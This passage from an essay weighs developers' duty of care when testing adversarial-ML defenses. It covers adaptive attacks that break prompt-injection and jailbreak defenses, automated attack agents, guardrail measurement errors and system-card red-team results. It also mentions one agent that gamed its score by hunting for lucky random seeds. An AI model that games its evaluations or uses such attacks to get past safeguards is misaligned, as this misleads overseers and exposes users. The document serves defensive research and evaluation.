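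If the break holds up, the simplest response is to publish the lower figure wherever the old one appears. AI-Guardian's developers acknowledged Carlini's break, discussed the defense with him and commented on a draft of his paper. Dhillon and Carlini's 2020 erratum was a correction from the attackers' side.

Narrowing the claim is also legitimate if part of it survives. Zhu and colleagues could have said that AI-Guardian resists attackers who cannot query the defended system, provided that they tested this. The narrower claim has to be public. The developers of the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality made their disclaimer privately, which did not help people who had only read the paper. If none of the claim survives, as with a robust accuracy of 0 percent, the developer should withdraw it. Withdrawal need not imply misconduct, since an honest error can leave a result just as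 wrong.

Patching the defense is the riskiest response. If the evaluation is at fault, the developers should correct it and report the new results. Changing the defense instead creates a new claim, which needs its own threat model, description and adaptive attack. The figures in the Sabre paper do not apply to a version with a component that the paper does not mention.

Patching until the known attack stops working is also risky, because a change can stop the attack either by making the model more robust or by masking its gradients again, and masking is far easier to do by accident. A developer who keeps whichever change defeats the attack will therefore tend to end up with masked gradients. In Learned Hand's terms, each break of this kind raises *P*, the probability of another hidden flaw, and so raises the amount of testing that is reasonable before the next release. After the first break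 of Sabre, that testing should at least have included checking that the gradients reached the pixels, repeating the test at a budget of 0.5, and designing an attack on the new component. After the second, it would have been wise to ask someone outside the project to attack Sabre.

Continued reliance on a refuted result becomes reckless when the developer understands that the result is probably false but still presents it as true. Receiving an email about a break is not enough, because the developer may not have read it or may have good grounds for doubting it. But a developer who refuses to look at a credible and reproducible break knows there is a serious risk of misleading people and has chosen not to find out. Leaving an old paper online without a correction is less serious than advertising its figures to new users, though it becomes harder to defend as more people rely on the paper.

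The same test applies to other researchers. A researcher is careless if they compare a new defense with ME-Net's original accuracy because they never looked for later attacks. If they know a later attack broke ME-Net but use the original figure without disclosing that, they are reckless at best.

The original claim for Sabre was negligent, and the later releases point to inadequate retesting, since a small code change undid the repairs. This does not establish recklessness, because developers can sincerely believe they have found the last bug and be wrong several times in a row. A finding of recklessness would need evidence of what Diallo and Patras knew and had tested before each release. By the third release, however, they could no longer reasonably treat the failure of their own attacks as a sign that the defense worked.

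## Whether difficulty, cost and incentives excuse weak testing

In his 2020 essay, Carlini, who breaks defenses himself, gave three reasons why leading conferences keep publishing broken ones: testing is difficult, qualified reviewers are scarce, and developers have little to gain from testing thoroughly. All three are plausible, but they excuse a developer only if a competent and honest researcher in the same position would have tested no better.

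### Difficulty

A bug in ordinary training code usually lowers the score, so the researcher looks for it, but a bug in an attack used to test a defense raises the measured robustness, which is the result the developer hopes for. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues warned that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in applying them, and that after months of work on a defense it is easy to assume that it works.

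The time that testing takes is a weaker excuse for developers than for anyone else, because a developer who has just finished a defense has working code and a trained model, and knows every design choice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five-sixths of their time on the ICLR 2018 defenses rebuilding them, which the developers had already done. Carlini and colleagues met the same obstacle when they assembled AutoAdvExBench, a collection of published defenses for testing automated attackers. They found 211 suitably varied papers with public code, but after a few hours' work on each they could get the defenses from only 46 to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The ICLR attacks took little time, but they were not necessarily easy, since three specialists carried them out and a newcomer would have needed longer.

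Some newer problems are harder still. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that language model research deals with less clearly defined problems than research on small changes to images, where progress was already slow. In *AgentDyn* (2026), for example, attacks designed by hand for each scenario succeeded against GPT-5-mini only 2.1 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 percent for standard attacks. The paper concludes that finding strong attacks on the latest models remains a challenge for the whole field.

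The difficulty of testing can excuse a developer for missing an attack, but not for making a confident claim, because the harder a test is to perform well, the less a failed attack shows. A developer who knows that good attacks are hard to find has reason to claim only that the defense resisted the attacks they tried.

### Lost publications and sweeping claims

Carlini describes a developer who has spent six months building a defense. If they break it, they have a negative result, which conferences seldom accept. The attack is hard to publish too, because researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defense a contribution, according to the AutoAdvExBench paper. So a careful developer may end up with no paper while a less careful colleague gets one. Carlini doesn't believe anyone plans a bad evaluation. He thinks developers spend little of their limited time on work that nobody demands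 and that can only hurt them.

Carlini also thinks that reviewers encourage overclaiming. As far as he could tell in 2020, a defense paper had to claim high accuracy under every threat model to get into a leading conference, and good papers with narrower claims never got in. A reviewer comparing two submissions may find the broader claim more impressive and cannot easily see that it is false. Carlini offered this as an impression, without figures on rejections. "Never" is too strong, because ICLR 2018 accepted cascade adversarial training even though its developers reported low robust accuracy.

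These pressures do not make weak testing reasonable, though they explain much of it. In Learned Hand's formula, the burden *B* is the effort and expense of running the test. Losing a publication is not part of that burden, because the publication would have rested on a false claim. Clifford's shipowner had the same incentive to avoid an inspection, since it might have forced him to pay for an overhaul, but nobody would accept that as a reason not to inspect the ship. The loss *L* includes harm to other people, so a developer who considers only their own career leaves out most of what belongs in the calculation.

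The incentive to claim too much is an even worse excuse than the incentive to test too little, because a developer who has run out of time can still describe accurately what they tested. A developer who knows that their tests support only a narrow claim, but makes a broad one to satisfy reviewers, is reckless rather than merely negligent.

### Unequal demands on attacks and defenses

A related complaint is that the field expects more of defenses than of attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense has to work across many models, datasets and attackers without making the model slower or less accurate. Zhang classified the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security research and counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers.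 At the major security conferences, attack papers outnumbered defense papers by at least about two to one.

The counts do little to excuse the developers of the defenses discussed so far. At NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the conferences from which Tramèr and colleagues took their thirteen broken defenses, Zhang found slightly more defense papers than attack papers. The counts are also limited to papers cited in the reviews, as Zhang acknowledges.

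Defenders face a heavier burden of proof than attackers partly because of what each side claims. Zhang writes that "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential." A developer can reduce this burden by stating a narrower threat model. When attackers' poor experiments go unchallenged, as they did for two years with activation pruning, the remedy is to demand more care from attackers, since their lapses are no reason to trust an untested defense.

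### What acceptance by reviewers shows

A defense paper can be accepted without an expert reading it, although developers may cite acceptance as evidence that experts examined their work. Carlini estimated that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received between fifty and a hundred defense papers, far more than the few qualified reviewers could handle. As a hypothetical example, if a conference received 75 such papers, gave each to three reviewers chosen at random, and 30 percent of its reviewers could judge a robustness test, the chance that a paper got no qualified reviewer would be 0.7³, or 34 percent. About 26 papers would be reviewed without an expert reading them. Carlini concluded that a few broken defenses will get in by luck.

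Acceptance by peer reviewers is weak evidence that the testing was adequate, because even an expert reviewer normally sees only the paper and does not rerun the experiments. The developers know what they left out, which attacks they abandoned and which odd results they could not explain, and they cannot pass responsibility for those decisions to reviewers who did not know about them.

Reviewers are responsible for flaws they could have seen. A figure in the Sabre paper showed the impossible accuracy, and the 2019 guidelines, which Carlini and colleagues wrote for reviewers as well as developers, explained how to recognise it. A reviewer who accepts the job without the necessary knowledge should say so, and the organisers should find someone who has it. But a reviewer's carelessness does not excuse the developer's. The owner of the barge *Anna C* had to bear part of the loss from its sinking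 even though other people had mishandled the mooring lines.

### Common practice

The largest recent count of testing habits comes from a neighbouring field, defenses against backdoors that attackers plant in models. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined 183 papers on such defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 58 percent of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defense, with 55 percent doing so at the AI conferences and 67 percent at the security ones. Abad and colleagues also write that developers "almost never" test against such attackers, which their count contradicts.

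Only a small fraction of defenses were reportedly tested on recent attacks, though no exact share is given. The newest of the five most widely used attacks dates from 2021. Only about 20 percent of the papers used ImageNet, and about 5 percent reported how long the defense takes to run.

These habits hid weaknesses. Abad and colleagues ran some of the defenses themselves, and on ImageNet only one both blocked the attacks and kept the model accurate. They used each defense's default settings, which probably made some look worse than they are. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each on average, although some runs on ImageNet had not finished after ten hours. It is unreasonable to expect one developer to compare many defenses at this scale, but reasonable to expect them to test a single defense against a few recent attacks.

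Customary testing is weaker for defenses that protect AI agents (language models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf). Most evaluations of these defenses use a fixed attack, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive. It deserves most weight when the people who follow it also suffer if it fails, because they then have a reason to take the right amount of care. Developers of research defenses bear little of the loss from a false claim, and their habits reflect the incentives that Carlini describes. Developers of backdoor defenses also have no settled custom. More than half considered an adaptive attacker, so a developer who did not cannot say that nobody expected it.

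### A worked cost calculation

Hand's formula can show how much testing is reasonable for a research paper and for a product a company ships. Here *P* is the chance that one more test finds a flaw the earlier tests missed. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that a new defense has a 50 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. A test costs $4,000 in staff time and computing, and finds 60 percent of the flaws that exist, independently of other tests. If *q* is the initial chance of a flaw and *n* tests have found nothing, the chance that the next test finds one is

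$$P_{n+1}=0.6\times\frac{q\,(0.4)^n}{q\,(0.4)^n+(1-q)}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the fraction is the chance that the defense is flawed after *n* clean results. With *q* = 0.5, the first test has a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw, and if it finds none, the second has about a 17 percent chance.

If the defense appears only in a research paper, the loss might be $20,000, mostly from time researchers waste building on it. The first test has an expected benefit of 0.30 × $20,000 = $6,000, which exceeds its cost, so skipping it is negligent. The second has an expected benefit of about $3,400, so the developer may reasonably stop.

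Now suppose a company ships the same defense in a product, and a missed flaw would cost its customers $2 million. The second test has an expected benefit of about $343,000. The seventh is still worth running, with an expected benefit of about $4,900, but the eighth costs more than its expected benefit of about $2,000. Stopping after one test is therefore negligent when a developer sells the defense in this product, although it was careful enough for publishing the paper.

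| Case | Initial chance of a flaw | Cost of each test | Loss from a missed flaw | Tests worth running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 50% | $4,000 | $20,000 | 1 |
| Research paper with a warning sign | 90% | $4,000 | $20,000 | 4 |
| Research paper with cheaper tests | 50% | $500 | $20,000 | 4 |
| Shipped product | 50% | $4,000 | $2,000,000 | 7 |

The assumption that tests are independent matters a great deal, because three versions of PGD that all fail against masked gradients amount to roughly one test. The loss from a paper is also hard to foresee, because a company may later adopt the defense without telling its developer.

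Published break rates are a poor basis for estimating *P*, the chance of a flaw. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, for instance, were not a random sample. Attack papers usually report many breaks at once because a single break is hard to publish, and researchers have little reason to write about a defense they failed to break. This selection makes the break rate look higher than it is. Other biases may make it look lower, because researchers ignore many obscure defenses, and some of those are probably worse than the famous ones. A developer can better estimate *P* from the design of the defense, how similar defenses have fared and any odd results.

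### Cheaper attacks by machine

Automation lowers *B*. In an early attempt, Yao and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that searches through combinations of known attack components, described in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. It found stronger attacks than AutoAttack for 10 of 23 defenses and gave similar results for the other 13, typically in half the time.

AutoAdvExBench tests whether language-model agents can do the whole job. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within the perturbation budget. An attack counts as successful if accuracy falls below half its ordinary level. In the version of March 2025, the best agent managed this for 11 of 51 implementations of real defenses:

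- It got 31 of them into a form that it could run on an image.
- It obtained gradients for 22.
- It made a single-step attack work on 13.
- It made an iterative attack work on 11.

Twenty of the failures thus came before any attack began, at a stage that a defense's own developer has already completed. But the agent never found the remedy when a defense had obfuscated gradients, so it was weakest against the flaw that human developers most often miss. By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues had used a combination of agents to raise the share of real defenses broken from 21 to 37 percent. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent. Model fees in the March version ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defense.

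Work from 2026 mostly concerns language models, and much of it deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 published attack methods and let them write, test and improve new ones. The best new methods succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82 percent of the time. The agents had developed the new methods on unrelated models. They mostly recombined and tuned published ideas, and did much worse without the collection of earlier attacks. The researchers argue that a defense should have to survive attacks of this kind before claims about it are considered credible.

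Other tools make it easier to repeat or adapt existing attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published attacks on language models into working code, with success rates that match the original papers. *AutoDojo* (2026) offers ready-made adaptive testing for defenses against prompt injection. Five of the ten defenses in its experiments almost completely stopped a fixed attack, but an adaptive attack succeeded more often against four of those five.

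Automated results still need a competent person to interpret them. In one *Claudini* run, an agent that had run out of real improvements began to game its score, for example by searching for lucky random seeds. The amount of testing also matters. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) had language models attack other models over several rounds and learn from each response. Attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time when only the first round counted, and between 7.9 and 16.8 percent over fifteen rounds. A developer who stopped after one round would have seen almost no successful attacks.

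An attack tool can also fail. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for agents, reports that AutoDojo hardly improved on the original attacks when tried with one model. The paper openly excludes AutoDojo from its main stress tests because it put little pressure on the defense. That was better than presenting the failure as proof of robustness, but the paper acknowledges that it still needed a stronger attack for that setting.

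### Whether cheaper testing raises the standard of care

Cheaper tests weaken a developer's excuse for weak testing if they are public, suited to the defense and within a competent developer's reach. In the worked example, cutting the cost of a test from $4,000 to $500 raises the number worth running for a research paper from one to four. The same reasoning counted against the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper*. A developer who releases a defense against prompt injection in late 2026 and tests it only with a fixed list of attacks therefore has a much weaker excuse than one who did so two years earlier.

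The change does not apply retroactively. Nobody can blame the developers of the ICLR 2018 defenses for failing to use an agent that did not exist, and a developer may not have time to learn a method that appeared a week before a deadline. The proposal in *Claudini* becomes part of the standard of care only as the tools prove reliable on more kinds of defense and competent developers learn to use them.

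Conferences also have one less excuse for not testing submitted defenses. At the highest price in the AutoAdvExBench experiments, running an agent on a hundred submissions would have cost $374 in model fees, plus computing time. The agent would have missed most flaws and could not have certified any defense as safe, but each successful attack would have given reviewers evidence they could check without being experts. Developers would mainly need to submit code that runs.

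## Whether the same standard binds developers of language-model defenses

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model produce something its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider uses hidden instructions to make the model act against its user. By the time developers began building defenses against these attacks, other researchers had spent years learning how tests of image defenses go wrong. Whether these developers were negligent depends on whether those lessons counted as known standards for them too.

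### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues fully or substantially defeated all twelve of the recent defenses they attacked. The fourteen researchers, including Tramèr, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Developers in this field usually test against a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models. Others run a generic attack from earlier work without adapting it to the defense.

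Nasr and colleagues followed the original test procedures but replaced the attacker. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed, let it adjust its attempts based on the results, and gave it plenty of computing power. They checked the successes by hand because attacks can also fool the models that grade them automatically. They also held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers.

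| Defense | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Make the user's task stand out in the prompt | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on attacks | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | over 90% |
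| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |

The tests differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the defenses, but they show that a static test can reveal little about how a defense will perform against an adaptive attack. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that 2 percent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, succeeded, but the adaptive attack reached 96 percent in the same setting. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1 percent succeeded.

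On a selection of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the contest participants succeeded in every one. The participants' figure means only that at least one person in a large crowd succeeded in each scenario, so it is weak evidence of a single attacker's chances.

Some of these results may fall outside the developers' threat models. The automated attack on the classifiers had access to their confidence scores, which an outsider attacking a deployed product might never see. But the contest participants, who had only limited information and feedback, also got past the classifiers.

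### The case that the standard was already known

All twelve defenses date from 2024 or 2025. The guidelines advising developers to attack their own defenses had been public since 2019, and Tramèr and colleagues had published their thirteen breaks in 2020. Developers might once have replied that this advice was about images, but not after October 2023, when researchers warned in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that work on language models risked repeating "the same pattern of faulty defense evaluations."

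Developers also had the means to test their defenses. Nasr and colleagues write that "existing attack ideas" were enough to break the defenses they studied when applied carefully to each one. Schwinn and Geisler had already broken Circuit Breakers with even less effort. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), they achieved a 100 percent success rate against both released models by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

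Tramèr and colleagues estimate that adaptive tests of image defenses were very rare in 2017 and normal by 2020. Language-model developers had therefore fallen behind the image-defense practice of 2020, but hardly behind that of 2015. Nasr and colleagues overrate the earlier testing when they call the testing of language-model defenses "strictly worse" than that of image defenses a decade earlier. The comparison with 2020 makes the case for negligence stronger, because by then researchers in a neighbouring field had already adopted the better practice.

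On this argument the danger was known, so *The T.J. Hooper* rules out the popularity of static test sets as an excuse.

### Why language models are harder to test

A developer can argue that the old standard did not cover text. If a developer claims that an image defense withstands changes of up to 8/255, anyone can measure whether an altered image stays within that limit. But a jailbreak can be any text of any length, and it succeeds only if the model's answer is harmful, which people may dispute. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) traces the difficulty to the ambiguity of alignment and the complexity of natural language.

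Whether a jailbreak succeeded is much more open to dispute than whether an image classifier labeled a panda a gibbon. In a June 2026 dispute, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information that was already public, SecurityWeek reported.

Automated attacks on text are also much weaker than PGD is on images. Nasr and colleagues describe the existing ones as slow, computationally demanding and often worse than expert humans, and acknowledge that their own are less reliable than PGD. One widely used attack queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times, to tune a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Skilled people can make up for this weakness, but large-scale human testing is expensive, and few academic groups could recruit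 500 skilled testers.

These replies excuse a developer for missing a difficult attack, but not for failing to try a tailored one. Some checks from image research have no counterpart here. Without a perturbation budget, for example, nobody can work out a limit like the one in the grey-image argument. Other checks carry over unchanged, such as trying the attack on the undefended model first. The developer can also start with the easiest form of human testing, trying to break the defense themselves, which Nasr and colleagues recommend to academic developers.

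The twelve defenses should not all be judged the same way. Data Sentinel's developers had tried both an automated attack and some hand-designed adaptive ones, so their failure to find a stronger attack is closer to an honest error. Meta SecAlign's 2 percent supports only a claim about AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Anyone who offered such a figure in 2025 as proof of robustness to prompt injection in general would have been negligent. Nasr and colleagues, not the developers, measured the 1 percent for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, so it is not evidence against the developers.

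Any doubt about the standard had gone by May 2026, when *Revisiting JBShield* described adaptive evaluation as "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims."

### Refusals that a guardrail did not cause

Even an adaptive attack can produce a result that gives a developer credit for somebody else's work, because it tests the whole system. A guardrail is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs. When a protected model refuses a harmful request, either the guardrail blocked the request or the model declined it because of its own training. Developers normally publish one total that combines both kinds of refusal.

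In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's. The guardrails they studied answer every blocked request with the same message, without passing the request to the model, so the researchers could count the guardrail's refusals by searching the stored responses for that message. They tested one text-only guardrail in front of two models, with 100 harmful requests in each run.

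| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

In one run, for example, the guardrail blocked 28 requests and the model refused 34 of the rest, so the guardrail accounted for 28 of the 62 requests stopped, or 45 percent. An ordinary paper's results table would describe all three settings in the same words.

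The setting that produced 99 percent cannot occur in real use, because no attacker supplies a plain copy of a disguised request. The test software creates this setting. The standard code for one defense stores a single text for each request and passes it to every part of the system, so it does not separate what the attacker sent from the text stored in the benchmark. Four other published test programs and the benchmark itself have the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues let a different defense read only what an attacker would send, its largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3, which was not statistically significant.

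Stronger attacks would not have exposed either problem. They might have reduced the number of refusals, but that number would still not show what had refused. A better disguise would not have affected a guardrail that was reading the undisguised text.

Zhang and colleagues do not regard the inflated setting as "a lapse of care", since anyone who copied the published code faithfully would reproduce it. That is a fair judgment on work done before their paper came out in August 2026. Those developers, like Dr Graham, relied on a normal tool with a hidden defect. The excuse is much weaker now, because developers can do the count without new experiments. It never applied to the problem with images, since a developer who knows that a guardrail reads only text also knows that it cannot screen a picture.

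The guardrail's share is not the number of harmful answers it prevented, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. A system may also be safe even if its guardrail contributes nothing, in which case the overclaim concerns only the benefit of the added part, as it did with parametric noise injection. But a customer may put the same guardrail in front of a model that refuses fewer harmful requests. With one such model, attacks sent as images succeeded 60 percent of the time without a guardrail, and 59 and 61 percent with two guardrails that read only text. A guardrail that could read images cut the figure to 2 percent.

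### Official guidance and public testing

The UK government's AI Security Institute has published advice on testing safeguards against misuse, which include defenses against jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand and what the developer is assuming.
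2. List the safeguards in the planned system.
3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan to test them again regularly, as new jailbreaks appear.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The institute drew on its own tests of leading models and consulted their developers. It later published an example of the last step in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The advice restores much of what is missing when there is no perturbation budget, because developers who follow it must say in words what would count as failure. One weakness of the advice as a standard of care is that it accepts static tests on existing datasets as one kind of evidence, so a developer who collected little else could follow all five steps and still publish a misleading result.

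The institute suggests bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find failures, among other sources of independent evidence. They let a developer draw on many skilled attackers without employing them. The system card that Anthropic published on 30 June 2026, a report on a model's abilities and risks, has a section on a live bug bounty across several kinds of product. If a bounty's participants find no failures, that proves only that those participants couldn't find any.

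Public contests also supply attacks for later tests, but in a weaker form. The security company Gray Swan selected 1,804 prompt injections from its contests for a benchmark with 37 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds on this benchmark 1.0 percent of the time. Anthropic reports results only for models that the contests had not targeted, because attacks tailored to one model would make the comparison unfair to it. Nobody had therefore designed these attacks to beat Fable 5.1, which makes them what researchers who work on image models call transfer attacks.

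### System cards with adaptive tests

Laboratories still run static tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on static jailbreak evaluations, alongside sections on multi-turn conversations and prompt injection. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card cites Nasr and colleagues as a reason not to rely on fixed datasets, and adds tests in which an automated attacker built by Gray Swan refines its attempts. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic gives the results with and without its probes, an extra safeguard that checks incoming material before the model acts on it.

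| Attacker | Without probes: attempts that succeeded | Without probes: scenarios broken | With probes: attempts that succeeded | With probes: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger version | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

A developer who published only the 1.0 percent from the fixed benchmark would have given a very different impression. The card also shows why the number of attempts matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

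$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At *p* = 1 percent and *k* = 200, this comes to 87 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so a reader cannot calculate one rate from the other. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time in tasks on a graphical screen, VentureBeat reports. The formula predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. A developer therefore has to state the setting as well as both rates.

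Some requests to Fable 5.1 trigger a classifier meant to stop hacking, which hands them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that the stronger attacker succeeded only when the older model responded, and never on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This safeguard therefore exposed users to a model that was easier to attack. The result does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack alone, because the classifier, not chance, decided which requests it answered.

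The jailbreak tests include failures too. One outside company spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking and found no technique that worked across tasks. Its testers reported 11 possible breaks, which Anthropic reviewed. It judged that one was permitted use and that six produced no working attack code. In the remaining four, the testers obtained working code only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic also discloses that Gray Swan mislabelled some runs in earlier cards, and gives corrected results.

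This is much better practice than reporting a near-zero figure from a static test, but it has gaps. Anthropic says Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 with its probes switched on might do better than 12.80 percent. The card's best result is no successful attacks in 110 web-browsing scenarios with the strongest safeguards on. It deserves the least confidence of the prompt-injection figures because the testers first developed those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic points out, however, that real attackers seldom know the exact task in advance or get 200 attempts unnoticed.

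### What a properly limited claim looks like

A claim about a language model cannot cite a perturbation budget, but it can specify what the attacker knew, how many attempts they had, what they were trying to achieve and who judged whether they had achieved it. For an invented product, it might read as follows:

> In October 2026 we tested version 3 of our email assistant with its filter switched on. The attacker knew how the filter worked and could see the assistant's replies, but not the filter's scores. We trained the attacker against this version and gave it 200 attempts at each of 50 tasks. The attacker made the assistant forward private messages in 2 percent of attempts, and at least once in 14 of the 50 tasks. Without the filter, the attacker succeeded in 9 percent of attempts. The filter also blocked 1 percent of harmless emails. We did not test images or attachments.

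The figure for harmless emails matters because a defense can stop every attack by refusing everything. Anthropic openly accepts that the classifiers for Fable 5 block more harmless requests than those for earlier models, because it gave them a wider safety margin to be more confident of catching harmful ones. The comparison without the filter keeps the developer from crediting the filter with stopping attacks that the model would have refused on its own.

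Limits help only if readers notice them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that after the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure covers only that technique, so a reader who took it for the share of all jailbreaks blocked would be badly misled. Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but a jailbreak could be serious without being critical. Anthropic rates severity by how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. It also says that it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

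A modest claim can also rest on a weak test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates defenses that sit outside the model and control what an agent may do. The researchers call their results preliminary, give the sample size as three, and leave stronger models and stronger attacks to future work. They report that attack success stayed low under an adaptive attack, falling from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. If 4.2 percent is the rate for the ordinary attack, as the comparison implies, the drop is a warning sign, because an adaptive attacker can always use the ordinary attack and should do at least as well. The drop may be chance with so small a sample, but the result supports a claim of 2.6 percent no better than thermometer encoding's white-box test supported a claim of 80 percent.

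A claim also applies only to the version of a system that was tested. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September 2026 and announced the next version ten weeks later, on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone who wanted to make the same claims about Fable 5.2 had to run the tests again.

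## Legal responsibility when a defense is sold or relied on

A false robustness figure in a research paper mostly wastes other researchers' time. Once a company builds the defense into a product, the figure becomes an advertising claim, and the defense's failure can hurt people who never read the paper. An injured person may sue under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence. A regulator may also act against the advertising claim, even if nobody has suffered a loss.

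### Duty and loss

Suppose a company sells delivery drones with a defense for their cameras, and a prankster's printed pattern makes a drone fly into a pedestrian. The pedestrian has no contract with the company but can still sue it. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that US tort law requires companies to take reasonable care towards everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. This general duty covers injury to people and damage to property. Duties concerning other kinds of harm are more limited.

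A negligence claim also requires a kind of loss that the law recognizes. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that courts often dismiss claims for purely financial losses, such as lost profits, and leave them to contract law. A business that loses customers because its content filter failed would therefore usually have to rely on its contract with the seller.

The drone company might blame the prankster. Courts tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, but a company that sells protection against hostile inputs would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable. It has a better argument on causation, which is that more testing would not have made the drone safer if no available defense would have stopped the pattern. The pedestrian could answer that an honest test would have led the company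 to keep the drone away from crowds.

### The missing standard in 2018

Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, considered a similar case, in which adversarial examples cause a consumer drone to do damage. They could not say whether the manufacturer would be liable. The industry had no established practice for protecting models against adversarial examples, so courts had no standard for telling negligent development from responsible development. It could also be hard to establish which component had failed, because a drone maker might take a model from academic researchers, convert it to run in different software, and host it on a commercial cloud service.

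Siva Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to test new defenses with public toolkits, report shortcomings and invest in shared benchmarks. They also wanted systems to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an attack.

Researchers have since done much of this for image classifiers. An expert witness can now use AutoAttack, RobustBench and the 2019 guidelines to tell a court what a competent test includes and roughly what it costs. The guidance for language models is newer and less exact.

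Guidelines for testing a defense still don't set how robust a product must be before it is sold. A drone maker could test perfectly, measure 60 percent robust accuracy, and have no guidance on whether that is enough to fly over a street. Records matter as much as they did in 2018, because without the camera's images the pedestrian may be unable to show that the pattern caused the crash.

### Security promises and commonly known attacks

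The closest US precedents concern advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and in the early 2000s it began applying the ban to companies that made false promises about computer security.

The clothing company Guess told online customers that it kept their personal information, including card numbers, "in an unreadable, encrypted format at all times." The FTC said this was untrue and that the website had been vulnerable since at least October 2000 to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the site expects ordinary text. In February 2002 a visitor used it to read customers' card numbers, and Guess settled with the FTC in 2003.

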